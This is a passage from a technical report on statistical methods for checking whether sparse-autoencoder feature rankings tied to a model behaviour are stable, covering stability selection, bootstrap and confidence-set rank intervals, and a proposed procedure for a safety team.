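We can estimate what a ranked feature set would gain from stability selection by again assuming that a feature's score is inversely proportional to its rank, that the standard deviation of its score across prompts equals its mean, and that errors are normal and independent across features. With 35 prompts, an ordinary top 100 includes about seven features from outside the true top 100, so it misses about seven that belong there. Stability selection with $\pi = 0.9$ keeps about 78 features. On average, fewer than one of these is from outside the true top 100, but the method misses about 23 of the true top 100. With $\pi = 0.1$, it keeps about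 122 features and misses fewer than one of the true top 100.

The threshold should therefore depend on the claim. A team needs a high threshold to say "these are the features", but if it wants to leave nothing important out, it needs one well below the usual range and has to accept a longer list.

### The bound on false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on $V$, the number of false selections:

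$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\,\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

Here $q$ is the average number of features that each half-sample selects, and $p$ is the number of candidates. For a top-100 list with $\pi = 0.9$, $q^2/(2\pi-1)$ is 12,500. Dividing by the two million features in OpenAI's dictionary gives a bound of 0.006 expected false selections. If only 5,000 features are real candidates, the bound rises to 2.5.

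The larger figure is safer, because counting features that could never have made the list lowers the bound without improving the selection. Also, 2.5 is an expected number of falsely selected features, not a percentage. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) calls this the "per-family error rate". An expected 2.5 false selections would be tolerable if 78 features passed the threshold, but alarming if only five did.

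The proof is short in the version by Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*. They split the data into two halves that share no prompts, use both, and repeat this with new random splits, 50 times by default. Suppose a feature has a probability $s$ of making the list from any one half. The two halves are independent, so it makes both lists with probability $s^2$. To reach an overall frequency of $\pi$, it must make both lists in at least a fraction $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. Markov's inequality then gives

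$$P(\text{frequency} \ge \pi) \le \frac{s^2}{2\pi - 1}.$$

If every false feature has $s \le q/p$, adding up the limits on their chances of passing, over at most $p$ features, gives Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound. With 5,000 candidates, $s$ is at most 0.02 and each false feature has at most a 0.05% chance of passing, so the expected number of false features that pass is at most 2.5.

Markov's inequality is usually far from tight. Shah and Samworth show that the bound improves if the fraction of splits in which a feature appears on both lists has a single-peaked distribution, as it did in their simulations. With 50 splits, this lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 0.9.

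### What counts as a false selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann need two assumptions to get $s \le q/p$. Their selector must do no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The false features must also be *exchangeable*, which implies that each has the same chance of being selected. This second assumption is doubtful for SAE features, which vary widely in how often and how strongly they activate.

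Suppose 50 features are unrelated to the behaviour, so their true average scores are zero, but their scores vary far more across prompts than any other feature's. In any sample, about half of them will have large positive averages and make the top 100. Half-samples are drawn from the same dataset, so a feature whose average is high by chance on all 35 prompts will usually have a high average on 17 of them too. For a feature with an even chance of making the list, the selection frequency is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore reaches 0.9 about one time in ten, so about five of the 50 pass, whereas the bound for two million features was 0.006.

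Shah and Samworth avoid the assumption by changing what they count. They pick a level $\theta$ and limit the number of selected features whose probability of making the list from half the data is at most $\theta$:

$$E\big(\text{number selected with } s \le \theta\big) \le \frac{\theta}{2\pi-1}\,E\big(\text{number of these in one half-sample's list}\big).$$

This holds for any selection procedure. They suggest $\theta = q/p$, which treats every feature with a below-average chance of making the list as irrelevant. But the 50 noisy features have $s = 0.5$, so a bound with $\theta = 0.02$ doesn't cover them. Raising $\theta$ to 0.5 would cover them, but if those features fill 25 places in a typical half-sample's list, the bound is at least 16 features, which is of little use.

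In regression, a false selection is a variable whose true coefficient is zero. Few active SAE features can have an effect of exactly zero, so a safety team would more naturally call a selection false if the feature would not make the list with unlimited prompts. Neither bound limits the number of false selections in this sense. A feature whose true score is exactly at the cut-off also has an even chance of making each list, so its selection frequency reaches 0.9 about one time in ten.

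Stability selection and confidence intervals for ranks account only for sampling noise. If an attribution formula overrates a feature on every prompt, as zero ablation does with the tiles that reconstruct a massive activation, the feature can have a selection frequency of 1 across 100 runs, which makes the error look more trustworthy than it would after a single run.

The theory also requires the prompts to be independent, so near-copies of one prompt must not end up in both halves. Each half must be processed separately. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), a recent extension for correlated variables, requires any tuning parameter to be fixed in advance or computed from each half alone. This would apply to the average activation $\bar{a}$ in OpenAI's formula if the researchers estimated it from the same prompts.

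### Near-duplicate features

A common objection to stability selection is that near-duplicate features divide the selections between them, which lowers each one's selection frequency. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves this for the lasso in a simple case where two variables are almost perfect copies of an important hidden variable and a third has a weaker effect of its own. With enough data, the lasso almost always picks one of the copies first and the weaker variable second. The weaker variable's selection frequency therefore approaches 1, while each copy's approaches only one half.

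In a simulation with ten copies of a strong predictor, each copy was selected less often than many variables that predicted the outcome less well. Stability selection with a high threshold could therefore drop all ten.

The lasso does this because the second copy adds almost nothing once the first is in the model. Attribution instead scores each feature from its own activation and direction and the gradient, whether or not a similar feature is already on the list. If two features have nearly the same direction and activate together, they get nearly the same score on every prompt, so usually both make the list or both miss it. The objection therefore mostly fails for a ranking from a single SAE.

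It comes back if the SAE itself divides the work. Sparse training gives an SAE little reason to activate two near-duplicates on the same token. Suppose the cut-off is an average score of 1.5, and a feature with a score of 2 splits into two features, each active on half of the prompts. Each of the two averages 1, so neither makes the list. Stability selection can't reveal the problem, because both have frequencies near zero. The team would have to add up the scores of similar features before ranking them. (OpenAI's projection variant avoids this, since it gives parallel directions similar scores.)

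Retraining the SAE causes a more basic kind of splitting. Each feature belongs to one dictionary, so if a team pools the lists from five SAEs, no feature can appear on more than one list. The team has to count groups of matching features instead.

Faletto and Bien provide a way to do that. They sort the variables into clusters and count a cluster as selected whenever at least one of its members is:

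$$\hat\Theta(C) = \text{fraction of half-samples whose list includes a member of } C.$$

In the example with two copies, the cluster's frequency approaches 1. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds when clusters replace variables, however the variables are divided into clusters. Faletto and Bien then average a cluster's members, giving more weight to those selected more often. A safety team could steer with a similar average of decoder directions, but it would need to test whether the average works as well as the individual directions.

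Large clusters can look stable by chance. If 50 irrelevant features each have an independent 2% chance of making the list, at least one will make it 64% of the time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the stricter alternative of counting how often *all* members of a set make the list. For features from several SAEs, a simpler safeguard is to allow each cluster at most one feature per SAE and to fix the clusters before looking at any rankings. The usual matching threshold, a decoder cosine of 0.7, is too lenient for forming these clusters.

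In *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) draw a random subset of the variables as well as the observations each time. This can help in regression because near-duplicate variables don't always compete with each other for selection. When scores are computed one feature at a time, leaving features out only changes the cut-off for selection.

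### Bootstrap intervals for ranks

A selection frequency depends on one cut-off. To show how far a feature might move up or down the ranking, a team can draw many bootstrap samples of its prompts, rank the features on each, and report the range that contains a feature's rank 95% of the time. This range is a prediction interval, intended to show where the feature would rank if somebody repeated the study with new data. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) studies when this method works.

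The method works well when the true scores are far apart compared with their standard errors, but it fails near ties. Suppose two features have the same true score, so either is equally likely to rank higher in a new study. In the actual sample, one will be ahead by luck. If it is ahead by one standard error of the difference, it also ranks higher in about 84% of bootstrap samples, because those samples vary around the observed gap rather than the true gap of zero. A larger sample doesn't help, since the observed gap shrinks at the same rate as its standard error. The method fails for the same reason when two features' true scores differ by only about one standard error, as they do for most features near the cut-off of a top-100 list.

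Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw bootstrap samples of $m$ prompts, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. In the example, the leading feature then ranks higher with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m = n/10$, this is 62%, much closer to the correct 50%. However, the smaller samples have less power to detect real differences. Two features separated by three standard errors would keep their order in 99.9% of ordinary bootstrap samples but in only 83% of the small ones.

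Hall and Miller applied both versions of the bootstrap to a ranking of 75 Australian secondary schools by exam results. The ordinary 95% intervals were more than 14 places wide on average. With samples about a third of the original size, the intervals were 58% longer, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. Hall and Miller also analysed rankings of a very large number of closely spaced items, the case most like an SAE dictionary, and found that the ordinary bootstrap gives intervals of the right order of magnitude but not the right length.

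They raise another problem for data such as gene measurements, where each person supplies a value for every gene. Resampling whole people makes the genes' resamples depend on each other, which can distort some estimates of how much the ranks vary. They therefore suggest resampling each gene separately when the genes are only weakly related. This would be risky for attribution scores, because it would discard the correlation between features scored on the same prompts, which makes small differences detectable.

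### Confidence sets and tests for the top of the list

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, found that simple bootstrap intervals failed to cover the true ranks. They instead compare every pair of features with a paired t-test on the two features' scores for the same prompts, and correct for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower. With 95% probability, the intervals from best to worst possible rank all contain the true ranks at once.

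This also gives a list suited to a claim of completeness. If a team keeps every feature whose best possible rank is 100 or better, the list contains the whole true top 100 with at least 95% probability. The list can be much longer than 100, however. (Economists use the same kind of counting. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) applies it to rank societies, and Morgen and Wilhelm (2024), in *csranks*, provide software for inference about ranks.)

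With 5,000 candidate features, the method needs about 25 million one-sided tests, so each test must meet a very strict threshold. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, 35 pairs of answers would be too few, because the t-statistic would have to reach about 7.8 and even a comparison with a feature that always scores zero would give only about 5.9. With 148 pairs, the number OpenAI collected for undue validation, the list would contain roughly 230 features, which is a reasonable number to steer with.

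A claim about only the highest-ranked feature may need much less data. In *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, Hung and Fithian (2016) proved that for many common distributions, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is a valid test of whether the winner is really the best, with no correction for the number of competitors. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) extends the idea to normally distributed scores with unequal variances, and Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, apply it to attribution scores for a model's inputs.

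One of their procedures tests the first-ranked item against everything below it, then the second, and so on until a test fails. In the illustration with 35 pairs, if the averages equal their expected values, the first feature passes with a p-value of 0.008 and the second fails with a p-value of 0.10. A team with OpenAI's sample size might therefore be able to defend the claim that its top feature has the highest score, but no further claim about the order.

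Another procedure tests whether a top-$k$ set is exactly right by comparing each selected feature with each excluded one. Every comparison has to succeed, including the one between the 100th and 101st features, so the test will practically always fail with a cut-off at 100. It would work better with a cut-off at a large gap in the scores.

Goldwasser and Hooker assume that the scores are unbiased, normal and independent across features. Shared prompts break the last assumption, although the procedures remained valid and slightly conservative in their experiments. They also warn against collecting data until a test succeeds, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Their sequential version allows for repeated testing, so it suits a team that expects to add prompts as it goes.

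### First uses in interpretability

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly learned features and whose edges are the features' estimated effects on one another. Parekh computes one graph for each prompt, prunes it with several combinations of thresholds, and records the fraction of pruned versions that contain each edge. Edges in every version form the "core", other edges in at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

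If the thresholds are chosen so that each pruned graph contains the next smaller one, the core is just the smallest graph. Parekh therefore combines strict thresholds for nodes with loose ones for edges, and vice versa. Across nine such combinations, the graphs for a prompt had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Similarly, the top 50 features in a ranking are always among the top 100, so trying several values of $k$ on one ranking does not test its stability.

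Parekh tested whether the core affects the output by copying its nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared in any version. This is good evidence that the core has causal influence. But in another of Parekh's analyses, an edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with its approximate ablation effect, so stability is a poor substitute for measuring effects.

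*CIRCUS* provides no error guarantee, as Parekh acknowledges. The analyst picks the thresholds rather than sampling them at random, so the proof for half-samples doesn't apply. An edge could also be in the core for one prompt and absent for a paraphrase. The method adds just 5.5% to the time of a single attribution run, but it covers only one of the choices that affect a circuit.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) build a consistency check into the score they use to rank features. Their method, Neural FOXP2, looks for SAE features that make Llama-3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They measure how much more active a feature is on text in the target language than on the same text in English. They then increase the feature's activation by three different amounts and take the median effect per unit of increase. The score is the product of the two measurements, or zero if either is negative,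 so a feature that is active on Hindi text but makes Hindi output less likely can't rank highly. Using the median also gives some protection against effects that appear at only one steering strength. The score doesn't show whether other prompts or another SAE would give the same features.

### A procedure for a safety team

Nobody seems to have published a test that repeats a behaviour-specific feature ranking across prompts, attribution methods and SAE seeds together. The following procedure combines the methods above with the checks from earlier sections, and it is untested as a whole.

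1. Before computing any scores, write down the claim, the reference value, the output measure, the cut-off and the selection threshold. Set aside some prompts for the final test.
2. Run the model once on each remaining prompt and answer, and store the activations and gradients. Leave out tokens with massive activations and features aligned with PC1, unless PC1 carries information that the model needs.
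3. Split the prompts into random halves 50 times, keeping prompts with the same wording together. Rank the features on each half and record their selection frequencies.
4. Swap the "misaligned" and "acceptable" labels in a random half of the answer pairs, and repeat step 3. Do this many times, and count how many features pass on average.
5. Repeat step 3 with other estimates of the same effect, and settle disagreements by ablating the disputed features.
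6. Train several more SAEs from different seeds, with the data in a different order each time. Match their features, then rank the features of each SAE on the same halves.
7. Steer with the features that pass, using the prompts set aside at the start.

The last step follows a rule from ordinary machine learning. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) combines selection frequencies with a strict separation between the data used to select features and the data used to test them, because reusing data makes results look better than they are. Barnard also notes that the formal error bounds don't always hold beyond linear models.

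Step 4 estimates the number of false selections without assuming exchangeability. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of every feature's score on that pair, so after random swaps no feature should consistently favour the "misaligned" answers, and any that still pass do so by chance. The 50 noisy features from the earlier example would produce about five false selections here. Step 4 would not detect a formula that overrates the same features on every prompt, because the random swaps cancel that kind of error.

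The first four steps take little compute. Processing 35 pairs means running 70 prompts with their answers, which takes about as much compute as 210 forward passes. Storing one score per pair for two million features takes about 280 megabytes, and every later ranking is arithmetic on these scores. New SAEs for the same layer can reuse the same activations and gradients.

Step 5 takes more compute because integrated gradients with ten points need roughly ten times as many gradient computations, and every disputed feature needs its own ablations. Steering also takes a lot of compute, but the team would have had to do it anyway.

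Step 6 takes most of the compute, and a handful of SAEs gives only rough answers. If a cluster makes the list in all five of five SAEs, the 95% lower confidence limit on its chance of making the list in another SAE is just 55%. Raising that limit to 90% would take 29 SAEs, with the cluster on the list in every one. Training 29 dictionaries of two million features is unrealistic for most teams, but a team could train 29 smaller ones to find out which kinds of feature tend to recur.

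The team should also report the frequencies separately for each SAE and method instead of pooling them. Suppose a cluster makes the list in 60% of all runs. If the rate is about 60% for every SAE, the problem is sampling noise, and more prompts will help. If the cluster makes the list in every half-sample for three SAEs and in none for the other two, more prompts won't help, and the team would need to find out whether those two SAEs lack the feature, have split it into several, or contain it with a lower score.
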